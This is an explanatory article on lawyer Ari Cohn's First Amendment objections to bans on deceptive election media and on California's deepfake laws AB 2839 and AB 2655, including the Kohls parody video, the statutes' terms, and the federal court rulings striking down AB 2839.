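# Ari Cohn on California's Election Deepfake Laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655

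## The two California laws and the video behind them

Ari Cohn is an American lawyer who specialises in the First Amendment, which bars the US government from abridging freedom of speech. He became the first Free Speech Counsel at TechFreedom, a technology policy group in Washington. He had moved to the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonprofit that defends free speech, by 9 December 2024, the date of a *Tech Policy Podcast* episode listed on Chartable. He has since returned to TechFreedom, which announced the move in its *First Amendment Gumbo* newsletter.

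In 2023, during his first stint at TechFreedom, Cohn told a US Senate committee that a proposed federal ban on deceptive AI-made election media would be unconstitutional. A year later, California enacted two laws on the same subject. Assembly Bill (AB) 2839 lets people sue those who distribute "materially deceptive" media about elections, and AB 2655 requires large online platforms to remove or label it. Both mainly target deepfakes, which are audio, images or video digitally made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Cohn's testimony predates both laws, so how far his reasoning applies to them depends on their exact terms.

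### The Harris parody

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, for roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube. On 26 July 2024, he posted a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" to both sites, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Harris, then Vice President, was the likely Democratic candidate for president and had just released an ad launching her campaign. Kohls kept many of its visuals and the "Harris for President" branding, added some real older clips of her, and replaced the voice-over with an imitation of her voice. In his version, "Harris" says that she is the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate", calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire", and describes her four years under "the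 ultimate deep state puppet". Two specialists in AI-generated media examined the audio for Swenson's *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (2024) and confirmed that AI tools had produced much of it.

Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day. His caption was "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji, and it did not mention parody. Viewers had to click through to Kohls's original post to see the disclosure. By 29 July X showed more than 123 million views for Musk's post. Some participants in X's "community note" feature, which lets users add context to one another's posts, had suggested a label, but none had appeared by the afternoon of Sunday, 28 July. ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, a later version of the story, reported that late that day Musk made clear the video was satire and pinned Kohls's post to his profile.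 By then many people had probably seen the video without Kohls's disclosure.

Two people who commented on the video disagreed about whether viewers would believe it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Swenson that most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, though he thought hearing the words in her voice made the video much more powerful. Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought most people would believe it because it played on things already said about her. Neither cited a test on actual viewers. Their disagreement matters because both California laws depend on what a "reasonable person" would take to be authentic.

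California Governor Gavin Newsom responded on X on 28 July that the law ought to forbid faking a politician's voice in this way, and promised to sign a ban within weeks. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Posts AI-Generated Propaganda in Push to Get Trump Elected* reproduced his post. Musk replied with a crude pun and the claim that parody is legal in America.

The bills Newsom had in mind were older than the video. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced AB 2839 on 15 February 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April. AB 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, was before the state Senate Judiciary Committee on 2 July. The committee's analysis for that hearing, *AB 2655 (Berman)* (2024), gives other examples of the problem, including January 2024 robocalls in which a voice resembling Joe Biden's advised New Hampshire voters to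 skip the presidential primary. Kohls's video could therefore have influenced only the last weeks of the bills' passage, although the court order describes AB 2839 as a response to his videos and other deepfakes.

Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on 17 September 2024. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024) also announced a third law, AB 2355, which requires a disclosure on electoral advertisements that contain AI-generated or substantially altered material. California already had a narrower law from 2019, which covered deceptive media of candidates in the 60 days before an election. AB 2839 was an urgency measure and took effect immediately, fewer than 50 days before the general election. AB 2655 was to take effect in the new year, so only AB 2839 would be in force for the presidential vote, as Skadden's *California Enacts New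 Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) pointed out. On the evening of the signing, Musk promoted the Harris video again, writing that the governor had just made it illegal and that it "would be a shame if it went viral". Kohls had already sued that day, as Nguyễn (2024) reported in *2 of California's 3 new deepfake laws are being challenged in court*.

### AB 2839: suits against distributors

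The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), applies to any "person, committee, or other entity" that distributes an advertisement or "other election communication". An advertisement is a communication authorised or paid for to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. An "other election communication" is almost any other public communication, by broadcast, telephone, text message, internet or print, that concerns a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the count. An unpaid YouTube video about a candidate counts as one, even if a private individual made it.

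The communication must contain materially deceptive content. The legislature defined this as audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or modified digitally, so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for "an authentic record" of what it depicts. Deepfakes are one example, but media edited in ordinary software without AI can also qualify. Minor changes, such as brightening a picture or reducing background noise, do not count.

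The content must also be likely to cause harm, and the kind of harm depends on who or what it depicts. If it shows a candidate doing or saying something they did not do or say, it must be "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". If it shows an elections official, such as a poll worker, or misrepresents a voting machine, ballot or voting site, it must be reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in the outcome of an election. For an elected official who is neither a candidate nor an elections official, such as a governor who is not running, a likelihood of either harm is enough, provided that the false words or deeds are connected with a California election. The plaintiff never has to prove that the harm occurred.

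The distributor must also act "knowingly" and "with malice". Malice here means knowing the content was false or acting with reckless disregard for the truth, and it doesn't require spite. The 2019 law had a stricter requirement, an intent to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive a voter. Under AB 2839, a parodist who doesn't want to deceive anyone still meets the malice requirement because he knows the politician never spoke the words.

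The ban covers the 120 days before any election in California. It continues for 60 days afterwards only for content that depicts elections officials or voting equipment. For content that depicts candidates or elected officials, it ends with the election. Press reports, and to a lesser degree the court order, describe the later period more broadly than the law's text does. For the election of 5 November 2024, the 120 days began on 8 July, before Kohls posted his video, but the law did not yet exist when he posted it.

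Candidates and committees taking part in the election may sue, as may elections officials and any "recipient", meaning anyone who sees or hears the content. A plaintiff can ask a court to stop the distribution, award damages, or both, and these cases get priority on the court's calendar. The plaintiff must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. A plaintiff who wins an order against distribution recovers legal fees, and in a damages suit whichever side wins recovers them. News broadcasters and periodicals are exempt from the ban if they make clear that the content is not authentic. The act imposes no liability on interactive computer services, which include platforms such as X and YouTube.

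AB 2839 permits parody only if it carries the label "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with "image", "audio" or "video" in the blank. In visual media the label must be easy to read and at least as large as any other text, and in a video it must stay on screen throughout. In audio-only recordings, a speaker must read it aloud at the start and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than two minutes. Kohls's title would not have complied because it contained the word "parody" but not the required sentence. A compliant label would have had to be at least as large as any other text in his video, including the campaign branding. Anyone who removes a required label, or knowingly republishes the content without it, also breaks the law, and a court may treat either act as evidence of intent.

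California has since rewritten these provisions in AB 502, which Newsom signed on 19 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026). It took effect at once to cover that November's election. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), the period before an election shrinks from 120 days to 30, and the longer period for elections officials and equipment now ends 38 days after the vote. The person depicted, candidates, committees and elections officials may sue, but ordinary viewers no longer can. The content must now be "material to a voter's electoral decisions" or to public confidence in the election, rather than likely to harm a candidate's prospects. Parody needs no label if a reasonable person would recognise it as parody. When a video needs a label, the type must be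 at least 4 percent of the picture's height or width, whichever is less, and no longer has to match the largest text on screen. The definitions of malice and of materially deceptive content are unchanged. Kohls and the other plaintiffs challenged the 2024 version.

### AB 2655: duties for platforms

AB 2655 applies to the companies that carry the content. The enacted text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2655* (2024), covers any public website or application that had at least 1,000,000 California users in the preceding 12 months, including social media, video-sharing sites, advertising networks and search engines. It defines materially deceptive content much as AB 2839 does, but it mentions chatbot output and omits the word "intentionally".

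A platform must give California residents an easy way to report content, and within 36 hours of a report it must tell the person who made it what it has done or declined to do. If the content meets the conditions for removal, the platform must remove it as soon as it determines this, and no later than 72 hours after the report. The June 2024 draft would have required platforms to block such content even if nobody had complained. The final law keeps part of that requirement. Once a platform has removed an item, it must use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify identical or substantially similar copies, and must remove those too.

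The removal duty covers false depictions of candidates that are reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, and false depictions of elections officials or elected officials that are reasonably likely to undermine confidence in a result. "Candidate" is defined more narrowly here than in AB 2839. It includes only candidates for president, vice president, state superintendent of public instruction or a "voter-nominated" office, chiefly seats in Congress and partisan state posts, so the duty does not cover a fake of someone running for city council. The duty applies only if the platform knows that the content meets these conditions or recklessly disregards that fact. It runs from 120 days before an election through election day, and for 60 more days if the content concerns elections officials.

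Platforms need only label other content with the words "This ____ has been manipulated and is not authentic", which users can tap for an explanation. The labeling duty applies to content that would qualify for removal but was posted outside the removal period, and to materially deceptive content in election communications that the removal duty does not cover, such as a faked picture of a voting machine. Platforms have the same 72-hour limit for adding the label. The labeling duty begins six months before an election and ends on election day, or 60 days later for content about officials, equipment, the count or the electoral college.

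Under AB 2655, any resident may complain to a platform, but only candidates and certain officials can sue. A candidate, elected official or elections official can sue after making a report if the platform has not replied within 36 hours or if they disagree with what it did. The state Attorney General, district attorneys and city attorneys can sue without making a report first. All of them must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. They cannot win damages, only a court order requiring the platform to remove or label content or to run the complaint procedure properly.

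AB 2655 exempts satire and parody. The legislature did not define either word, so a platform that receives a complaint about a video like Kohls's has 72 hours to decide whether it is parody. If it is, the platform may leave it up without a label. Under the 2024 text of AB 2839, though, a viewer could still have sued Kohls for distributing the video without a label.

### The constitutional terms

Courts first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on false recordings of candidates is content-based because nobody can tell whether it applies to a recording without checking what the recording shows. A ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is not, since it treats an ice-cream seller and a candidate alike. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California classified AB 2839 as content-based.

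Courts presume that a content-based law is unconstitutional and uphold it only if it survives strict scrutiny. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, that it is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts little speech beyond what the interest requires, and that no less restrictive means would serve that interest. California's legislature evidently wrote with this test in mind, since the findings that open both acts declare the provisions "narrowly tailored" to a "compelling interest" in free and fair elections. Such declarations do not bind a court.

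One possible less restrictive means is counterspeech, which is answering false speech with more speech instead of banning it. A rebuttal from the Harris campaign, a newspaper's fact-check, and the note that X users proposed for Musk's post would all be counterspeech. The classic statement of the idea, in the 1927 Supreme Court case *Whitney v. California*, is that where there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence".

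Because a lawsuit over these questions can outlast an election, Kohls asked on his first day in court for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement of a law while the case is decided. To get one, a plaintiff must show that he is likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest. The court granted Kohls's request against AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, fifteen days after Newsom signed it.

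## Cohn's First Amendment argument against bans on deceptive election media

Cohn does not appear to have published anything specifically about AB 2839 or AB 2655, so his view of them can only be inferred from *AI and the Future of our Elections*, his written testimony of 27 September 2023 to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration.

The testimony concerned S. 2770, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar, the committee's chair, had introduced with Josh Hawley and others two weeks earlier. The bill barred anyone from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or visual media of a candidate for federal office in order to influence an election or raise money. Media met that definition if it looked or sounded authentic and would either give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of someone's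 words or conduct than the unaltered original would, or make them believe that someone had said or done something they never did. The candidate could sue for damages or for an order to stop distribution. The bill exempted parody and satire outright.

### When the law may punish a lie

The First Amendment does not protect a few long-recognised categories of speech, such as fraud, defamation and incitement. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the government asked the Supreme Court to add false statements to that list in order to uphold the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. The Court refused and struck the Act down, though no opinion won a majority. Justice Kennedy's plurality opinion applied strict scrutiny. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, because the Act dealt with "easily verifiable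 facts".

Cohn cared most about a point on which both opinions agreed. Laws against fraud and perjury survive because they are tied to specific harms. A fraud victim relies on the lie and loses something as a result, and perjury disrupts the work of government. The Stolen Valor Act, by contrast, punished a lie whether or not it hurt anyone.

*Alvarez* did not settle the debate about political deepfakes. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that it would be a further step to rule that lies get as much protection as true speech. He added that some courts might say "it's different when it's a deepfake".

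Cohn also distinguished lies about the electoral process from lies about what he called "electoral substance". The first kind misleads people about when, where or how to vote, and he accepted that the government may punish it. He cited a prosecution over social media posts meant to convince people they could vote by text message, and cases over robocalls telling residents of Black neighbourhoods that police and debt collectors would use mail-in voters' personal information. Existing laws against such lies apply whatever technology is used, so he saw little need for new ones about AI.

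Courts have overwhelmingly applied strict scrutiny to laws against lies about electoral substance, meaning candidates and issues, on the principle that voters, not officials, should judge what is true in a political debate. S. 2770 targeted such lies.

### Fraud, defamation and forged speakers

S. 2770 could have avoided First Amendment scrutiny if it had covered only fraud and defamation, but Cohn argued that it went well beyond both. Fraud requires someone to rely on the falsehood, and the bill did not. Defamation requires injury to reputation, but the bill presumed that injury by declaring every violation defamatory per se. Cohn thought this absurd, because a supporter who circulated a flattering fake of a candidate would have defamed the candidate. He also doubted that Congress could add a category to defamation, which is state law.

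Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, defended regulation at the same hearing. He said that the First Amendment protects a candidate who mischaracterises an opponent's position. He considered a deepfake different because its maker fabricates the opponent's speech instead of giving an opinion about the opponent, and he saw no First Amendment right to do that (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023).

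Cohn replied that fraud "generally requires reliance and damages", and that a law which presumes them is no longer a fraud law. His reply answers the claim that a deepfake ban is just a fraud law, but not Potter's broader point, since the Stolen Valor Act dealt with people who lied about themselves and *Alvarez* didn't involve faking someone else's speech.

Cohn's written testimony also addressed the objection that Breyer's more lenient test might apply, since whether a candidate said certain words looks like an "easily verifiable fact". He answered that lawmakers want to regulate deepfakes because they are hard to detect, which makes them harder to verify. This is one of his weaker arguments, because a reporter can establish that a recording is fake by calling the campaign, even though a listener may be unable to tell by ear. Cohn himself relied on that kind of checking when he argued that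 true speech can defeat deepfakes. His stronger answer was that the bill's definition was broad enough to cover valuable political speech as well as plain lies about who said what.

### Evidence of harm

Under strict scrutiny, the government must identify an actual problem and show a "direct causal link" between the harm and the restriction. Cohn's main precedent here was *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which a federal appeals court considered a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot questions in political advertising and campaign material. Minnesota offered no empirical evidence that such claims changed elections. It argued that common sense was enough, but the court dismissed this as conjecture.

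Cohn thought Congress was in the same position. He argued that deepfakes had played no meaningful role in the 2020 election, and that better tools were not proof that they would in the next one. He added that polarised voters tend to distrust material that makes their own candidate look bad. In his spoken testimony, he cited a study that found political deepfakes no more credible than media manipulated without AI.

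At the hearing, Senator Jeff Merkley cited a 2020 study in which 85 percent of viewers found deepfakes credible. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, cited a RAND study of more than 2,500 people in which between a third and a half thought a deepfake was accurate. Cohn's point was about whether deepfakes change votes, and neither figure showed that they do. But his own evidence was also thin, consisting of one experiment and an election held before the newer tools were widely available.

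The next round of elections partly supported Cohn. In *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn't Deepfakes*, Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, wrote that deepfakes had not yet caused the problems it had anticipated. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared predictions of AI-driven manipulation with the elections of 2023 and 2024 and advised against alarm. Public Knowledge also warned that the visible flaws in most fakes would soon disappear. Cohn's objection was therefore a serious problem for a legislature acting in 2023 or 2024, but a later one could try to answer it with better evidence.

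### Too much speech and too little

A law that passes the necessity test must still be narrowly tailored. Cohn argued that S. 2770 covered too much speech in several respects:

- It applied even where the overall message was true, because it asked only whether the media gave a false impression of someone's words or conduct.
- It applied to a clip sent to a relative as well as to an advertisement shown to millions.
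- It had no time limit, although a falsehood spread a year before an election leaves plenty of time for a reply.

The bill also covered too little. It mostly could not reach foreign actors, who are a large part of the worry about election deception. Cohn suggested that a domestic ban might even help them, since voters who believed deepfakes were illegal would be less wary. More importantly, the bill ignored deceptive editing done without AI, which has been used in American campaigns for much longer. When a law leaves out much of the problem it is supposed to solve, courts may doubt that it serves the interest the government claims.

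Cohn also objected to the bill's "reasonable person" test when Senator Deb Fischer asked about it. "Who knows what the reasonable person is," he said. He thought a viewer's education and digital literacy would affect what they took from an edited clip. The disagreement between Farid and Weissman over the Harris video suggests he had a point.

### The Romney advertisement

Cohn's best example was a 2012 advertisement in which Mitt Romney's presidential campaign used audio of a speech where President Obama said "you didn't build that", but cut a passage about the infrastructure that supports businesses. Without that passage, Obama seemed to belittle the work of business owners. The campaign maintained that the edited version still conveyed what Obama believed.

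S. 2770 would not have covered the real advertisement, because the editors did not use AI. If they had made the same cut with an AI tool, it seemed to Cohn that the bill would have applied, because the clip appeared authentic, left a fundamentally different impression from the full speech and aimed to influence an election. Viewers would have heard the same thing in both cases. The example supports both of his complaints about tailoring, since the bill would have ignored the version made without AI and banned the AI version, even though it was a political argument about Obama's views.

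The result under AB 2839 is less certain, though the choice of software would no longer matter. The advertisement was out by 20 July 2012, 109 days before the election and so within the law's 120-day period, and it was meant to damage Obama's electoral prospects. It is unclear whether it falsely appeared to be "an authentic record" and showed him saying something he did not say. He spoke every word attributed to him, but the advertisement left out a passage, and a viewer would have assumed that he spoke the remaining words consecutively.

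The malice requirement raises the same question, because the campaign knew what it had cut but could say that nothing in the clip was false. Obama would have had an arguable case, and that alone might have led a lawyer for Romney's campaign to advise against running the advertisement.

Potter would have allowed it. He told the committee that such editing is "defensible, permissible political speech" because the people shown really said the words, but he would not allow editing that made them appear to say words they never spoke. That rule is clearer than the text of S. 2770 or AB 2839. It is harder to apply to another of Cohn's examples, a 2020 video from Congressman Steve Scalise's office that used real words to create a question an activist never asked Joe Biden. The editors took the words "for police" from another part of their conversation and added them to the end of the activist's question.

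Senator Jon Ossoff asked Cohn about realistic deepfakes that deliberately put words in a candidate's mouth to mislead the public. Cohn said he thought he agreed "in principle" that the government could regulate them, but he didn't know how to write a law that would do so and "satisfy strict scrutiny".

### Rebuttals, lawsuits and labels

Even a well-drafted ban would have to be the least restrictive effective means of preventing the harm, and Cohn offered counterspeech as a less restrictive alternative. Candidates have press offices, and opponents and reporters watch them, so a false recording of a candidate is likely to draw a quick reply. He also suggested that Congress could promote digital literacy, which the study he cited linked to better detection of deepfakes.

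Potter doubted that a denial would be enough. He asked whether voters who see and hear a candidate making racist remarks in what looks like a secret recording will believe their own eyes or the candidate who says it is fake. Cohn recognised one possible exception, a lie released so close to the vote that nobody has time to answer it. He thought this period was getting shorter because rebuttals can go viral too. But a correction may still come much later than the original. Musk took two days to make clear that the Harris video was satire.

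Cohn also worried about enforcement. No technology could reliably detect whether AI had produced a piece of media, so a candidate could sue over almost any edited clip and leave its maker to prove that it wasn't made with AI. Under S. 2770, a defendant who won a damages suit could recover legal fees from an abusive plaintiff, but a defendant who defeated a request for an order to stop distribution could not. A candidate could therefore file many such requests to silence critics, at little risk.

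He was also sceptical of compelled disclosure. A separate bill, S. 1596, would have required paid online political advertisements to disclose any image or footage made with generative AI. Courts review disclosure rules under "exacting scrutiny", which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny but still requires a substantial relation to a sufficient government interest. Cohn wrote that the Supreme Court had accepted such rules where they told voters who was funding a campaign or who was behind an advertisement, but that the use of AI was no more relevant than the brand of camera.

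He also expected the labels to become useless. Ordinary production software uses AI for colour correction and noise reduction, so nearly every advertisement would carry a label, and "if everything has a disclosure, nothing has a disclosure". In *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, FIRE also warned that viewers who get used to labels may trust a fake that lacks one. Klobuchar told Cohn that she appreciated his comments on disclaimers and called the subject the most eye-opening part of the hearing.

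### How far the argument fits California's laws

Cohn has not himself applied these objections to California's laws, so applying them here is an inference. California's legislators avoided several of the faults he found in S. 2770. In *CITED*, Common Cause defended both laws as "narrowly tailored and carefully crafted".

Neither law is confined to AI, which is the clearest improvement. This removes Cohn's complaint about older editing methods, and a plaintiff no longer has to show which kind of software made the clip. But it also means AB 2839 reaches more speech, including edits like Romney's. The 120-day limit also helps, though almost four months leaves plenty of time to answer a false video. AB 2839 deals with public communications, so it probably doesn't cover a clip sent to one relative.

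The requirements of malice and likely harm bring AB 2839 closer to the laws that *Alvarez* left in place. California's lawyers made this argument in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), describing AB 2839 as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. Cohn's reasoning suggests replying that the law requires only likely harm, and that harm to "electoral prospects" is much broader than the injuries recognised in fraud or defamation, since any effective criticism of a candidate can cause it. Even the flattering deepfake he describes might violate the law, because it could harm the prospects of the candidate's opponent.

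Cohn's distinction between process and substance doesn't justify much of AB 2839 either. The provisions on candidates clearly regulate substance. The provisions on voting machines and polling places look closer to process, but they apply to fakes that undermine confidence in the result. His examples of punishable lies instead misled or frightened people about voting itself.

Two of Cohn's objections apply more strongly in California. Under S. 2770 only the candidate could sue, while the 2024 version of AB 2839 let anyone who received the content sue. The California law's clear-and-convincing standard of proof would help a defendant at trial but would not reduce the cost of reaching trial. AB 2839 also repeats the imbalance over fees in suits to stop distribution.

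The other is parody. S. 2770 would have exempted Kohls's video if a court agreed that it was a parody, while AB 2839 exempted it only if he added the state's label. Some of Cohn's arguments against disclosure don't apply to this label, because it would appear only on media that could fool a reasonable person and would tell viewers that the recording is not genuine, rather than what software made it. Potter thought that voters urgently need this information. But Cohn also cited the Supreme Court's 1995 decision in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, which held that wanting to give voters more information does not justify forcing a writer to add statements. That holding applies directly to a satirist who has to interrupt his joke with a label.

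FIRE, the group Cohn later joined, criticised both laws in September 2024 through Aaron Terr, its director of public advocacy. In *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*, Terr compared requiring a label on parody to making a comedian announce each joke in advance. He also warned that AB 2839 could punish people who share a deepfake to expose it. This risk is real because someone debunking a video knows it is false and so meets the law's definition of malice. That person could argue that the attached correction stops the video from looking authentic or threatening harm. If a court disagreed, the law would suppress the counterspeech that Cohn considers the proper remedy.

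Terr's second statement, *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*, was about AB 2655. In it he incorrectly wrote that AB 2839 "criminalizes" sharing deceptive content; that law only allows civil suits. His main argument was about incentives, which Cohn had not covered in his testimony on S. 2770 because he did not discuss duties for platforms. Terr expected people to flood platforms with complaints, many of them meant to silence political opponents. He argued that platforms that must decide quickly, and risk a lawsuit if they leave something up, will tend to remove lawful speech, and said this already happens under copyright law's notice-and-takedown system. He also argued that AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

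## AB 2839 in court: parody, labels and whether counterspeech is enough

AB 2839 took effect immediately, so it came before a judge earlier than AB 2655 did. John A. Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, heard Kohls's case and issued a provisional ruling against the law in October 2024 and a final one in August 2025.

California made its fullest defence between the two rulings, in the Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The state's lawyers began with deception unrelated to jokes, such as the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. They added the legislature's examples: a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe, a fake video of an elections official admitting that voting machines are insecure, and a call in the governor's voice telling millions of people that their voting site has moved. They argued that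 a voter who stays home because of such a call has hardly made a free choice.

These examples mattered because Kohls had challenged the law "on its face", asking the court to strike it down entirely, not only as it applied to him. Under the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), he had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. Protect Democracy (2024), a nonprofit that works on threats to democratic institutions, also argued in a proposed brief that the court had to look beyond Kohls, and that reasonable disclosure rules for deceptive political deepfakes could be justified.

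### The preliminary injunction

Mendez decided Kohls's first motion without a hearing. On 2 October 2024 he barred Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber from enforcing all but one provision of AB 2839. He found that the law probably violated both the First Amendment and California's free speech clause. He wrote that the state had a real interest in honest elections, but that most of the law worked as "a hammer instead of a scalpel".

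Mendez, of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, went too far when he cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the idea that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. *Sullivan* bars libel suits on behalf of the government itself, but it lets an individual official sue over a defamatory statement the speaker knew was false. California had modelled AB 2839's malice requirement on that rule. Mendez's other main point, that the law covered much more than defamation, had better support.

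The parody label failed mainly because of its size. Kohls said in his complaint that a label as large as the largest text in his video would fill the frame, and Mendez agreed that this would make the video almost unviewable. California wanted Mendez to apply exacting scrutiny, a more lenient test, but he said the label would fail that too because it would drown out the joke. He wrote that a sufficiently narrow label requirement might be constitutional.

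Mendez left one provision in force, the spoken disclosure for audio-only recordings, which he considered reasonable on its face and which neither side had specifically raised. It probably no longer required anything of anyone, since the disclosure was a condition for exemption from a ban he had just blocked.

Two other plaintiffs got the same protection before election day. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian who blogs about politics, had sued in another federal district on 30 September and asked for an emergency order. That court transferred their case to Mendez. On 22 October they and the state agreed that the Kohls injunction already covered them by its plain language, and Mendez confirmed this two days later in the *Stipulation and Order re Kohls Preliminary Injunction* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He later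 combined their case with Kohls's.

### Strict scrutiny and the exceptions for harmful lies

Both sides then asked for summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, available when no important fact is in dispute. Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, ruled for the plaintiffs on 29 August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). The parties agreed that strict scrutiny applied.

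Mendez found that the law also discriminated by speaker, since it let candidates post labelled fakes of themselves and exempted broadcasters from damages. He found that it discriminated by viewpoint too, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that helped one. The viewpoint finding is open to question, since a fake that flattered one candidate could still be illegal if it was likely to harm a rival.

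California argued that the law mainly applied to lies the First Amendment does not protect. Besides defamation, the state relied on *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld parts of an Idaho law against lying to obtain a farm's records, or lying to get a job there in order to injure the business. The court held that a lie loses protection if it is tied to a legally recognised harm or told for material gain. California reasoned that a candidate who misleads voters with a fake video gains votes, and that tricking voters is a kind of fraud.

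Mendez rejected both comparisons for reasons close to Cohn's: AB 2839 required neither actual injury nor reliance on the lie, and harm to "electoral prospects" went beyond defamation. He was most troubled that any recipient could sue, whereas only the person defamed can sue for defamation. The state's argument about material gain has a similar gap, because it fits a candidate who spreads a fake but not a stranger with nothing to gain, and the law applied equally to both.

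The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported California, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. But its *Kohls v. Bonta Amicus Brief* (2025) conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly", and Mendez quoted that phrase against the state.

California's remaining argument, based on *Moody*, was that most uses of the law would be legitimate. The Babylon Bee's *Response in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) answered that the law's distinctions between subjects, viewpoints and speakers made every use of it unconstitutional. Mendez agreed, citing *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks without weighing its legitimate uses against its illegitimate ones. He added that AB 2839 would fail the weighing test anyway. This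 second ground is safer because the first depends partly on his doubtful finding of viewpoint discrimination.

### A compelling interest, but other remedies

California won on one part of strict scrutiny. The plaintiffs denied that the law served a compelling interest, but Mendez accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. He relied on the New Hampshire robocalls and on the state's expert, R. Michael Alvarez of the California Institute of Technology. (Alvarez has no connection with *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court case about military decorations.)

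The state also had to show that no less restrictive remedy would work. It stressed that a plaintiff had to prove many conditions and that the ban applied only around elections. Its lawyers argued that close to the vote, people may act on a fake before they learn the truth. Mendez did not discuss the time limit in his analysis. The state's reasoning is strong for the last few days of a campaign but weak for the rest of the 120 days.

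He thought the legislature could have written a narrower law, covering only lies that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also have allowed suits only by candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech. He pointed as well to existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. California had replied that these do little about fakes that undermine confidence in a result. That was a reasonable argument, since a fabricated video of a malfunctioning voting machine may defame nobody. A law limited to false statements about voting procedures might not cover that video either.

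The remaining alternative was counterspeech, and here the two sides offered competing experts.

### The evidence on counterspeech

As the California Attorney General presented it, Alvarez mainly argued that political deepfakes are "sticky", meaning they keep influencing viewers who know they are fake. If so, a correction cannot undo the damage. He added that fakes often spread faster than the truth, and that many circulate in encrypted chats and private groups where officials cannot find and rebut them. He cited a public database of more than 800 political deepfakes.

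The plaintiffs' expert was a public health researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who studies online misinformation. Ayers, in *Declaration of John W. Ayers* (2025), replied that Alvarez had cited only three studies of political deepfakes, and that none of them showed stickiness or measured voting:

- Dobber and colleagues (2020) showed Dutch participants a fake video of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated him 4.31, against 4.62 in the control group. Their opinion of his party did not change.
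- Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the whole video, which ended by revealing the fake, and others saw shortened clips without the reveal. Those who saw the clips were not significantly more likely to believe that Obama had used the insult, but they were significantly more likely to answer "I don't know".
- Barari and colleagues (2025) presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren in several formats. The fake video deceived 42 percent of participants, audio 44 percent and text 42 percent.

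These results hurt California's case less than Ayers suggested. The Dutch effect was small, but it came from a single viewing. Ayers argued that "I don't know" was the right answer about Obama, since nobody can know what he says in private. But the people who saw the reveal could not know that either, and they were more certain. This suggests that a disclosure inside a video helps viewers, which was California's argument for its label. In the Warren study, deepfakes were no more deceptive than other invented stories, a finding like the one Cohn had cited to the Senate, but about two in five people still believed the story. Ayers had a stronger argument about stickiness, because he searched for studies comparing how long the effects of deepfakes and other misinformation last and found none.

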